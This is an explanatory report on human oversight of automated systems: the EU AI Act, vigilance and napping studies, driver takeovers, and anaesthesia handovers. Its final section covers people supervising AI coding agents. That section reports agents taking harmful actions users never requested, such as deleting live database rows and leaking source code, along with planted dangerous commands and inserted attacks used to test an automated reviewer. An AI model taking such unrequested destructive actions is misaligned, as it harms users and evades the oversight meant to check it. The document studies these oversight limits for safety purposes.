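Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a security camera with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This two-person rule is closer to the US Air Force's rule for nuclear weapons than to EASA's for cockpits, because both people must be able to judge the task. But they need not be in the same place or work at the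 same time. The Act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of them, and suggests that an automatic record may be enough to show that both checks took place.

The rule works well when a monitor is absent. If the second person is at lunch, the deployer has to wait, and the default is to take no action on the match. The delay may let a wanted person leave the station. A mistaken match could do the most harm in settings such as law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but the Act permits an exception in these four areas where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

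None of this applies yet. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk requirements. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use. It does not expressly require anyone to be watching at a given moment, and it does not mention breaks, sleep, shift changes or a maximum time without a monitor. The only lapse of attention it names is automation bias. Somebody has to press the stop button, and the article does not require the system to stop by itself when nobody is there, whereas UN Regulation 157 does require this for cars.

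A regulator could still argue that oversight is not effective if the only overseer is asleep, or that a highly autonomous system needs a check that its overseer is present, because oversight measures must suit the system's risks. The law's general wording allows these arguments, and may be sensible in a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices. But it also leaves each provider and deployer to decide how long a system may run unwatched and what should happen when its overseer does not respond.

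## Experiments on attention, naps and returning to a task

The EU AI Act also sets no limit on how long one person may watch a system without relief. Psychologists have studied how attention holds up over long watches since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The operators were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched.

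The psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated the problem with a clock test, which he published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank dial, one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report each jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes sessions of one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

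Observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Observers who took a half-hour break recovered fully.

Some of Mackworth's observers also had to listen for a telephone call. Waiting for it made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when they were called after an hour and urged to try harder. Telling other observers to expect more signals at a particular time made no difference.

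### Why detection declines

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them, or may recognise them as well as before but want to be more certain before responding. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by also counting false alarms. It measures sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals the observer reports and F is the share of harmless events reported as signals. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve.

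The invented figures below show three ways in which detection could fall from 85% to 75%.

| Observer | Signals reported | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 5.0% | 2.7 |
| Has become more cautious | 75% | 2.2% | 2.7 |
| Has become less able to recognise signals | 75% | 5.0% | 2.3 |
| Looks away 12% of the time | 75% | 4.4% | 2.4 |

An observer who looks away can seem less sensitive and more cautious, even if their sensitivity and caution are unchanged while they are looking. Klein and Feltmate (2025) consider this a serious problem for the many experiments that reported a loss of sensitivity (*The vigilance decrement*). False alarms are also rare in many of these experiments, which makes the differences hard to measure.

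The disagreement dates from 1963, when one pair of researchers attributed the decline to caution and another to lost sensitivity. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that recent analyses favour caution and lapses of attention. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) list possible reasons why observers become cautious or stop attending: exhausted mental resources, weakening control over attention, and a judgement that something else is more worth thinking about. They conclude that no single theory accounts for all the evidence, though recent experiments found a smaller decline among more motivated and interested participants.

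The cause of a decline in vigilance affects which safeguard would help. A camera could detect a monitor who looks away, but not one who sees a fault and hesitates to report it. Feedback might help the hesitant monitor. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) found that regular feedback can reduce the decline, though the benefit depends on the person's cognitive ability.

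Performance also depends on the task. Observers do worse when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. They do better when signals are frequent, and training with frequent signals improves their later performance even when signals become rare. In some experiments, observers watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours and their detection hardly declined, though they missed many signals throughout. In another, watching three displays made the decline begin almost immediately. The number of screens alone therefore does not determine whether a busy control room keeps its operators alert or overloads them.

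### How much a short break restores

In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) tested breaks of just under two minutes. They asked 266 students to watch small ovals flash on a screen and press a key when one appeared slightly farther from the centre than usual. Some students then rested, some switched to watching for a letter, and the others carried on. The researchers scored accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

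| Activity during the interruption | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 milliseconds |
| Watching for a letter | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 milliseconds |
| The same task | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 milliseconds |

Rest restored accuracy but did not fully restore speed. The resting students could see a countdown to the end of the break. Helton and Russell included it because people who don't know when a break will end may spend it watching for the task to resume. This is a reason to give a monitor a fixed break instead of telling them to relax until something happens.

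Changing tasks was a poor substitute for rest here, although *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* had proposed that briefly switching tasks would prevent the decline. Rest does not always work either. In *Face matching in a long task* (2015), regular compulsory breaks did not keep people accurate at comparing faces, a job closer to passport control than to watching ovals. A 2022 meta-analysis, *Give me a break!*, found that breaks of less than ten minutes left people feeling more energetic but did not reliably improve their later performance on mentally demanding tasks.

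A break also lets faults go unnoticed if nobody takes over. Suppose a monitor catches 85% of faults in the first half hour and 75% in the second, an average of 80% over the hour. A ten-minute break in the middle might keep the monitor at 85% for the other 50 minutes, but with no substitute during the break, the rate for the whole hour falls to 71%. With an equally good substitute, the rate would be 85%.

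### Naps in flight

A short rest does not remove the need for sleep. In *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX*, Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues (1994) tested whether a planned nap could keep airline pilots alert until landing. NASA ran the study, and the FAA co-sponsored it and gave the pilots permission to sleep, though it still bans such naps on airline flights.

The researchers randomly assigned 21 volunteers to a nap group of 12 and a no-nap group of 9. All flew Boeing 747s across the Pacific in crews of three. The study covered four consecutive flights, two by day and two by night, in the middle of a 12-day trip. Each pilot in the nap group could sleep in the cockpit seat for 40 minutes, while the no-nap group carried on with their usual duties for a matching period.

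Brain-wave recordings showed that the pilots slept during 93% of these opportunities. They took about six minutes to fall asleep and slept for 26 minutes on average. The researchers also gave both groups a ten-minute reaction test before the flight and three times during it, counting any response slower than half a second as a lapse. In the last 90 minutes of the flight, they checked brain waves and eye movements for signs of drowsiness.

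| Measure | Nap group (12 pilots) | No-nap group (9 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses during flight | 81 | 124 |
| Pilots with at least one sign of drowsiness in the last 90 minutes | 50% | 78% |
| Signs of drowsiness in that period | 34 | 120 |
| Signs of drowsiness between the start of descent and landing | 0 | 22 |

The no-nap group's reactions were 10% to 16% slower during the flights, but they were already at least 10% slower in the first in-flight test, which came before the nap. The groups had not differed significantly in the tests before take-off. The difference in reaction times widened during the flights, which supports a benefit from napping, but the nap probably explains only part of the gap.

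Two pilots in the no-nap group had 45 and 33 lapses. The other seven averaged 6.6 each, about the same as the nap group's 6.8. No pilot in the nap group had more than 14. Leaving out the worst two pilots from only one group is unfair, since the main benefit of a nap may be preventing very bad nights. But with so few pilots, chance could also have put two unusually lapse-prone people in the same group. The drowsiness recordings, particularly those from the descent, are stronger evidence for the nap.

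Four of the nine pilots in the no-nap group fell asleep during the 40 minutes when they were supposed to be working, one of them twice. Two of these five episodes lasted more than ten minutes. The pilots knew they were in a fatigue study, wore electrodes, and had two NASA researchers with them in the cockpit. If they could not stay awake under those conditions, an instruction to stay alert is a weak safeguard.

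Pilots who had napped performed better than those who had not, but did not rate themselves as more alert. Rosekind and colleagues conclude that sleepy pilots are poor judges of their own condition. This makes the first step of controlled rest less reliable, because in that step the pilots tell each other how alert they are and decide who should sleep.

Valk and Simons (1997) found a smaller benefit in *Pros and Cons of Strategic Napping on Long Haul Flights*. They collected data from 59 pilots on three-day trips between Amsterdam and North America. Each pilot was due to rest on one flight and stay awake on the other while a colleague rested. No researchers travelled in the cockpit. The pilots wore activity monitors and used palmtop computers to rate their sleepiness and test their performance.

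Of the resting pilots, 48% did not sleep on the daytime outbound flights and 41% did not sleep on the overnight return flights. Those who slept got about 15 minutes according to the activity monitors, or 19 by their own estimates. Some complained about noise, turbulence, visits by cabin crew and seats without a headrest. The NASA pilots may have slept more easily because they were further into a much longer trip. Most of them had built up a sleep debt, which averaged about nine hours by the ninth day.

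The rested pilots in the Dutch study felt less sleepy than their colleagues shortly before descent. They also did better on a tracking task about 15 minutes after the rest, but not significantly better just before descent. They were not significantly better at detecting signals at either time. Valk and Simons conclude that the rest improved performance up to the descent, but their results are stronger evidence that it reduced sleepiness over that period.

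Valk and Simons also asked the pilots who stayed awake how sleepy they had been while their colleagues rested. Most coped, but on the return flights two described themselves as foggy and two as fighting sleep. Pilots who were sleepy before their colleague's rest tended to be sleepy during it, so a crew can partly predict the problem. Valk and Simons recommend a fitness checklist for the pilot who will stay awake. They warn that a drowsy pilot might keep responding to an alertness alarm while neglecting the aircraft.

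Both studies had a third crew member in the cockpit, such as a flight engineer, so two people remained on duty during each nap. Neither tested the two-pilot crews that airlines now use, in which only one pilot remains on duty while the other naps. In the NASA study, the no-nap group fell asleep in five of at most 36 control periods, or about one in seven. If two people on duty each had that chance of dozing off, independently of each other, both would do so during the same nap about 2% of the time, compared with about 14% for a lone pilot. The real advantage of a third person is smaller because the whole crew is tired from the same trip.

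Pilots may use these naps often where an airline allows them. Hilditch and colleagues (2020) followed 44 pilots at a long-haul airline, who took controlled rest on 46% of 239 flights. Although controlled rest is meant for unexpected tiredness, the cabin crew's checks on the pilot who stays awake therefore matter on a large share of flights.

### Why the recovery period lasts 20 minutes

Sleep inertia tends to be worse after deep sleep, which is more likely in longer naps. People who are short of sleep enter deep sleep sooner. Waking at night, when the body clock promotes sleep, also makes sleep inertia worse. In the NASA study, deep sleep made up 11.6% of naps on night flights and 4.3% on day flights.

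In laboratory studies reviewed by the Fatigue Countermeasures Working Group, the effect of a nap depended on its length and the time of day. After a short night, a ten-minute afternoon nap made people more alert within five minutes, and the benefit lasted up to an hour. A 30-minute nap could take another 30 minutes to help, but its benefit lasted two hours or more. A ten-minute nap at four in the morning only kept performance steady, and one at seven made it worse immediately after waking.

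Impairment is usually worst right after waking and eases quickly over the first 10 to 15 minutes. Most of what remains disappears within 20 to 30 minutes. The working group also notes that NASA tested its pilots 10 minutes after the rest, Valk and Simons tested theirs after 15 minutes, and in both studies the rested pilots did better on average than the comparison group. It therefore recommends at least 20 minutes of recovery after a nap of less than 30 minutes.

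The laboratory findings support this rule better than the cockpit studies do. NASA did not measure sleep inertia, and its nap group was already faster before the nap. In the Dutch study, more than 40% of the resting pilots never fell asleep. They had no sleep inertia to recover from, so including them makes the average recovery look faster. The working group says that night flights may need a longer recovery, while the NASA researchers thought 10 to 15 minutes might be enough. Twenty minutes is a reasonable minimum for pilots who can wait, but nobody has shown that every pilot is fit to fly after that time, particularly in the early morning hours.

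### Taking back control of a car

The driver of an automated car may be wide awake but unprepared to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people use an automated car in a simulator and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. Half did so within 4.6 seconds when they had been monitoring the car, and within 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. Times ranged from about two seconds to almost 26.

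This spread matters more for safety than the median, because the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 would be enough for a typical driver in this experiment but not for the slowest. The drivers were under no time pressure, so some may have been slower than they needed to be.

Drivers take over from an automated car faster when the request is more urgent. Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Takeover times also tended to vary more between drivers in studies with longer average times. In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues found that drivers given five seconds' warning instead of seven acted sooner but generally made worse decisions.

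These times measure when a driver touches the controls or starts to steer or brake, and understanding the traffic can take longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. The participants then placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds. Placement improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest time tested.

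Steering also takes time to recover. *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane after the automation switched off. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds. A driver can therefore take the wheel within the regulation's ten seconds and pass the car's attention check, but still misjudge how fast another car is approaching.

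The layout of a few cars is also fairly simple to learn. An air traffic controller taking over a position has to understand a colleague's plan, and a developer returning to an AI agent may have to reconstruct hours of decisions. Neither can expect to be ready as soon as they get access to the controls.

### Rare events outside the laboratory

The pointer in Mackworth's clock test made a double jump 36 times an hour. By contrast, a pilot may go years without a colleague collapsing, and a reactor operator may never see a serious accident. A researcher needs roughly 72 events to estimate a detection rate of about 75% to within ten percentage points. The clock test produces that many in two hours, but if the event happened once in every thousand hours of work, collecting them would take 72,000 hours.

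Experimenters make rare events common, which changes how people behave. Observers catch a larger share of signals when signals are frequent, and drivers respond faster after a practice takeover. Both effects make laboratory results overstate how well someone would handle the first emergency of their career. Other differences have the opposite effect. A student watching ovals in an experiment has little reason to care about missing one, whereas a pilot has training, colleagues, alarms and a personal interest in landing safely.

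The tests also measure only part of the job. Rosekind and colleagues say their reaction test was not a direct measure of flying performance, and a study of 21 pilots on four flights each could not show whether naps prevent accidents. A driver in a simulator knows that a crash will hurt nobody and that the experimenter has probably planned something.

Airport security has a partial solution to the shortage of real events. Some X-ray machines insert images of fictitious weapons into pictures of passengers' bags, then show whether the screener caught them. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and lets managers measure detection during ordinary shifts. But it also makes weapons appear more often, so the measured detection rate may be higher than it would be with real weapons alone.

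## Hospital studies of breaks and handovers

Real complications are common enough in hospitals that researchers can study what happens when a monitor steps away without having to insert fictitious events. During an operation, an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist stays with one patient, watches their breathing and circulation, and adjusts the drugs. Long operations run past meal times and the ends of shifts, so a colleague often covers a break or takes over for the rest of the operation. Many hospitals record these changes, as well as which patients later died, had complications or were readmitted. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of patients whose anaesthetist changed with thousands whose anaesthetist stayed.

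### Errors found by a fresh pair of eyes

An early study, *Critical incidents associated with intraoperative exchanges of anesthesia personnel* (Cooper, Long and colleagues, 1982), reviewed 1,089 reports of preventable errors and failures in anaesthesia. According to the *Summary Table of Intraoperative Handoff Studies*, a relieving anaesthetist discovered and corrected an error in 28 of the incidents, and in 10 an error was linked to the relief itself.

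Cooper's group had already interviewed anaesthetists at one teaching hospital about incidents they remembered. The anaesthetists often described disconnected breathing tubes, accidental changes in gas flow and mistakes with drug syringes. An anaesthetist who knocks a gas control usually doesn't know it, so has no reason to check the setting again. A colleague who has just walked in has to read every setting to find out what is going on, and may notice that one is wrong.

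The counts don't show that relief prevents nearly three times as many errors as it causes. Unnoticed errors go unreported, and if a newcomer gives the wrong drug after a poor briefing, colleagues may blame the newcomer and overlook the briefing. The ratio may also vary between hospitals. In preliminary results from a second hospital, relief caused as many incidents as it uncovered. Cooper's group suspected that the two hospitals handed over responsibility differently, and concluded that relief was good practice only when information and authority were transferred carefully.

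### Why handovers look more dangerous than they are

Later researchers used hospital records to count harm to patients. Saager, Hesler and colleagues (2014), in *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, studied 135,810 adults who had surgery other than heart surgery at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. In total, 8.8% of patients with no anesthesia handover died in hospital or had a serious complication. The figure rose with each handover and reached 21.2% among patients with four or more.

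Most of that increase comes from the operations themselves. A ten-hour operation on a very sick patient is dangerous no matter who is monitoring the patient, and it is also likely to run past the end of a shift. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor (here the length and difficulty of the operation) makes both the handover and the bad outcome more likely.

Saager and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age and health, the diagnosis, the procedure, and its start time and duration. They reported the result as odds, the number of patients who have a bad outcome divided by the number who don't. Before adjustment, the odds were 2.8 times as high with four or more handovers as with none. After adjustment, each handover raised the odds by 8%, which compounds to about 36% for four. For a patient who starts with an 8.8% risk, one handover would add roughly 0.6 percentage points.

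Jones and colleagues published a larger study in the medical journal JAMA in 2018. It covered 313,066 adults in Ontario, Canada, who had major surgery expected to last at least two hours. In 5,941 cases, one anaesthetist handed over to another for the rest of the operation. The researchers could identify these cases because the replacement had to submit a special billing code to be paid. They checked whether each patient died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days.

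At least one of these outcomes occurred in 44% of patients with a handover and 29% of those without. But the two groups had very different operations. Those with a handover had a median length of 275 minutes, compared with 180 for those without. They were also more often urgent or emergency operations (42% compared with 27%), and nearly three times as likely to be brain or related surgery. Jones and colleagues reweighted the patients so that the groups resembled each other on these and other measures, which reduced the gap from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8. If handovers caused all of the remaining gap, about one in every 15 patients handed over would have a bad outcome because of the handover.

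Reweighting corrects only for recorded differences. Suppose two operations both last five hours, one as planned and the other because of unexpected bleeding. A hospital can schedule the first for the morning, with an anaesthetist who will be there throughout. The second is more likely to run past the end of a shift, and the patient is already in trouble before any handover. The Ontario records did not show when during an operation the handover happened, and the researchers did not adjust for the time of day the operation started.

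### What happened when researchers assigned handovers at random

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets a handover. In the HandiCAP trial, run in Germany and published in JAMA in 2022, Meersch and colleagues randomly assigned 1,817 adults to have a complete handover during surgery or to keep the same anaesthetist throughout, and 1,772 completed the trial. The patients were due to have major surgery lasting at least two hours, and nearly all had a serious illness besides the reason for the operation. The main outcome was again death, readmission or a serious complication within 30 days.

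The table compares the trial with the adjusted figures from Ontario. Physician's Weekly reports the trial's results for the separate outcomes.

| Outcome within 30 days | Ontario, no handover | Ontario, handover | HandiCAP, no handover | HandiCAP, handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 29.1% | 35.9% | 33% | 30% |
| Death | 2.7% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Readmission | 6.9% | 8.1% | 16% | 13% |
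| Major or serious complication | 23.3% | 29.0% | 22% | 22% |

Patients in the trial did slightly better with a handover, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to 1.9 points more. The Ontario interval ran from 4.5 to 9.1 points more. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the disagreement. Either the Ontario adjustment left substantial confounding, or handovers there were more harmful than in the German trial.

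HandiCAP does not rule out a smaller effect like the one in Cleveland. An 8% increase in the odds would raise a 33% risk to just under 35%, which is within the trial's confidence interval. A trial would need roughly 24,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting an increase that small.

None of the German hospitals used a standardised handover protocol, according to ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesiology and intensive care, so an unusually good checklist doesn't explain how they avoided harm. But the trial's handovers were planned. In a typical case, the anaesthetic lasted about four and a half hours and the first handover came after about two hours and 25 minutes. Conditions would be very different for an exhausted anaesthetist handing over an emergency patient at three in the morning. The trial also can't show how much a patient gains when a tired anaesthetist goes home, since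 the ones who stayed had usually not been there very long.

The other cohort studies, which follow groups of patients without assigning handovers, disagree with one another. Terekhov, Ehrenfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, used nearly the same outcome as the Cleveland researchers on 140,754 anaesthetics in Tennessee and found no significant link between handovers and that outcome. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, also found no significant link after adjusting for factors including the length of the operation and evening or weekend starts. *Association between paediatric intraoperative anaesthesia handovers* (2021) found none in children.

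Studies of heart and chest surgery are less reassuring. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, which covered 102,156 heart operations in Ontario, found that patients with a complete handover died within 30 days at about one and a half times the rate of other patients. In *Impact of intraoperative anesthesia handover on major adverse cardiovascular events*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that handovers were associated with 24% higher odds of a serious heart problem within a week of chest surgery. A newcomer may have less time to catch up when a patient's condition changes quickly. But unrecorded problems are also likely to prolong these operations, which could make both handovers and poor outcomes more common.

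The most recent review, *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026), combined 14 studies with more than a million patients and estimated that a handover raises the risk of death or serious complications by 44%. Only one of the 14 studies, HandiCAP, was a trial.

The pooled estimate of a 44% increase is hard to reconcile with the eight studies behind it. The main adjusted results of seven range from an 11% reduction to a 23% increase, and the eighth, with only 927 patients, found a 44% increase. Any average of these results would be below 44%, so the pooled estimate probably draws on unadjusted numbers, which would bring back the confounding that the original researchers had tried to remove. Zou and colleagues warn that the studies differ greatly and cannot establish that handovers cause harm.

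HandiCAP is better evidence than the pooled figure. A planned handover in the middle of a scheduled operation probably adds little risk. Handovers late at night or during an emergency could still be harmful, and none of these studies randomized those handovers.

### Breaks after which the same person returns

Many of these studies leave out short breaks. Saager and colleagues counted an absence by a resident or nurse anaesthetist as a handover only if it lasted at least 40 minutes, and noted that most breaks at American hospitals last 15 to 30 minutes. They reasoned that returning to a patient one already knows is very different from taking on a new case. The Ontario records did not include breaks, so some patients in the "no handover" group probably had a substitute for part of the operation.

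Terekhov and colleagues examined breaks separately and, as Zou and colleagues report, found that patients whose anaesthetist took a break had about 7% lower odds of death or a serious complication (confidence interval 2% to 11% lower). In a smaller set of cases with more detailed follow-up, the odds were about 14% lower.

Breaks could plausibly help, because the anaesthetist rests, the substitute may spot an error, and the person who understands the case is back within half an hour. But confounding could also make breaks look better than they are. An anaesthetist is unlikely to take a break while the patient is bleeding heavily, so operations with breaks may be the ones that were going well. The study is therefore decent evidence that ordinary breaks do no great harm, but weak evidence that they save lives.

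Timing may be part of what makes breaks safe. In one Japanese hospital, specially trained clinical engineers monitored patients alone for about 146 hours in total while anaesthetists had lunch, attended meetings or helped colleagues. *Current Status of Clinical Engineer Anesthesia Assistants* reports that they did this when the patients' vital signs were stable.

A short break can also lead to a careless briefing. In *Understanding the perceptions and experiences of Certified Registered Nurse Anaesthetists regarding handovers*, one nurse said that a substitute covering a 15-minute break is told "the bare minimum" and doesn't know what will happen in that time. Another worried about taking over just after the patient has been anaesthetised, when tasks such as giving antibiotics may be unfinished. The substitute has full responsibility during the break, and a patient can deteriorate in much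 less than 15 minutes.

### Teaching doctors to hand over

Hospitals can also try to improve the handover itself. The best-known attempt is I-PASS, a programme for resident doctors, who are still in specialist training. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested it on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The name lists the five parts of each handover:

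- **I**llness severity: how sick the patient is.
- **P**atient summary: what has happened so far and the plan for treatment.
- **A**ction list: what the incoming doctor has to do.
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong and what to do then.
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor sums up what they have heard and asks questions.

The last part gives the outgoing doctor a chance to notice a misunderstanding, which can stay hidden in an air traffic controller's relief briefing.

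Residents also had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer course. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback, and a campaign with posters and a logo promoted the programme. Residents were supposed to give both a written and a spoken handover for every patient.

Each hospital measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then measured errors for another six, at the same time of year as the first period. A research nurse searched the records of every patient on the ward and collected reports from staff. Two doctors who did not know which period a case came from then decided whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient.

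| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% across 10,740 admissions. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the patients were no healthier than before and that the nurses were looking just as carefully.

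However, all nine hospitals adopted the programme, so the study had no comparison group over the same period. Other safety improvements could have contributed, though the hospitals started at different times, which makes a single outside cause less likely. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, and medication errors did not fall overall. The study also tested the whole package, so a hospital that adopts the five headings without the training cannot assume it will get the same result.

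Anaesthetists have less evidence that structured handovers protect patients. At one children's hospital, use of a checklist for handovers during surgery rose from 20% to 100% within two months, but that doesn't show whether patients did better. Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023) describes a study of outcomes in more than 120,000 operations between 2016 and 2021. In 2019, the hospital began encouraging staff to use a handover tool built into its electronic records. The tool listed the patient's medicines, estimated blood loss, events so far, the outgoing clinician's concerns and the plan for after surgery. Its use rose from about 30% of handovers to 90%, and the extra risk associated with handovers fell as use increased.

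This too is a comparison over time, and the later years include the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed how hospitals worked and which patients had surgery. The result is also hard to reconcile with HandiCAP, in which handovers without a standard tool did no detectable harm. Segal, who led the American study, has called for a randomised trial.

Researchers in Houston have started a trial that compares a handover aid in the electronic record with usual practice. According to the registry entry for *Improving Surgical Patient Outcomes Through Implementation of a SemiStructured Intraoperative Anesthesia Handoff*, they planned to enrol about 4,500 patients and finish in May 2026. If handovers raise the odds of a serious complication by only 8% or 9%, as the Cleveland and Wake Forest studies suggest, a trial of that size would probably fail to detect the benefit even if the aid removed all the extra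 risk.

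## Tests and usage data on people supervising AI agents

In the hospital studies, a trained person was watching the patient before and after every handover. It is less clear how much protection people provide when they watch an AI agent. Researchers can measure this fairly easily because they can show someone a dangerous command without running it, and software companies keep records of what their users approve.

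### One dangerous command per tester

The catch rates of 13.6% and 89% in the overnight example come from an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

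Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (about 14%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so a few careless people could not have caused the low refusal rate. The margin of error on that rate is about two percentage points either way.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. In the overnight example, an agent that asked about each of its 120 actions an hour would reach its fiftieth prompt in 25 minutes. If the developer stayed up to answer every prompt and caught 5% of harmful actions from then on, the chance of serious harm would fall only from 15.5% to about 14.7%.

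This decline resembles the one in Mackworth's clock test, but each tester faced only one planted command, so the decline is between different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when the command would appear. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, they may account for part of the decline.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so it is unclear whether they became worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve prompts in general. Late in a session, the testers refused clearly dangerous commands only slightly more often than Claude Code users in general refuse permission prompts of any kind, which is 3% of the time.

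People might catch more dangerous commands at work. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The experiment also had no group whose job was to look for dangerous commands, so it compares the reviewer with people clicking through prompts while doing something else. It does not show how many dangerous commands a careful person would catch.

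The planted commands may also have been easier than usual for the reviewer to catch, because a command inserted from outside could look more out of place than a mistake that arises during the task. But the reviewer did about as well in a harder test, in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

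### What users do with prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands that an attentive person would also approve, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. The testers' results, however, make habit a more likely explanation.

Many users have arranged not to see the prompts at all. Anthropic reports these figures, the first two of them from June 2026:

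- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom.
- 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command.
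- 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

Going home changes less for these users than it seems to, because the agent stopped asking for approval of those commands when the user wrote the rule, perhaps weeks earlier. Even at the desk, a user would see a dangerous command only by following the agent's work closely.

Claude Code can describe what it intends to do and wait for approval before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. The 39% is not a detection rate, because a user may reject a safe plan in favor of another design. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful to begin with. Still, users could hardly reject so many plans without reading them. A plan usually arrives once, near the start of a task, when the user is well placed to judge whether it describes the work they wanted, whereas a permission prompt may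 come after dozens of others that day and show a line of code that is almost always fine.

A person who approves prompts by habit adds little protection, so little is lost when they leave. Spending ten minutes reading the agent's plan before leaving may do more good than approving prompts all evening. But nobody has repeated the testers' experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan. The agent may also depart from the plan, or the plan may leave out the command that does the damage.

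### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 for severity, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

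Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the comparison has the same weakness as the hospital records. If users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake would be serious. Auto mode users may give their agents longer tasks, which would bias the comparison the other way.

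Counting only flagged sessions could also mislead. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the published percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have involved serious harm. Auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall. Anthropic has not published the number of sessions flagged in each mode, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

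Standing permissions also complicate the comparison. They all apply under manual approval, but auto mode ignores the broadest ones. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that no one was asked to approve. That would be a good reason to remove the permissions, but it would be weak evidence of how well people review commands.

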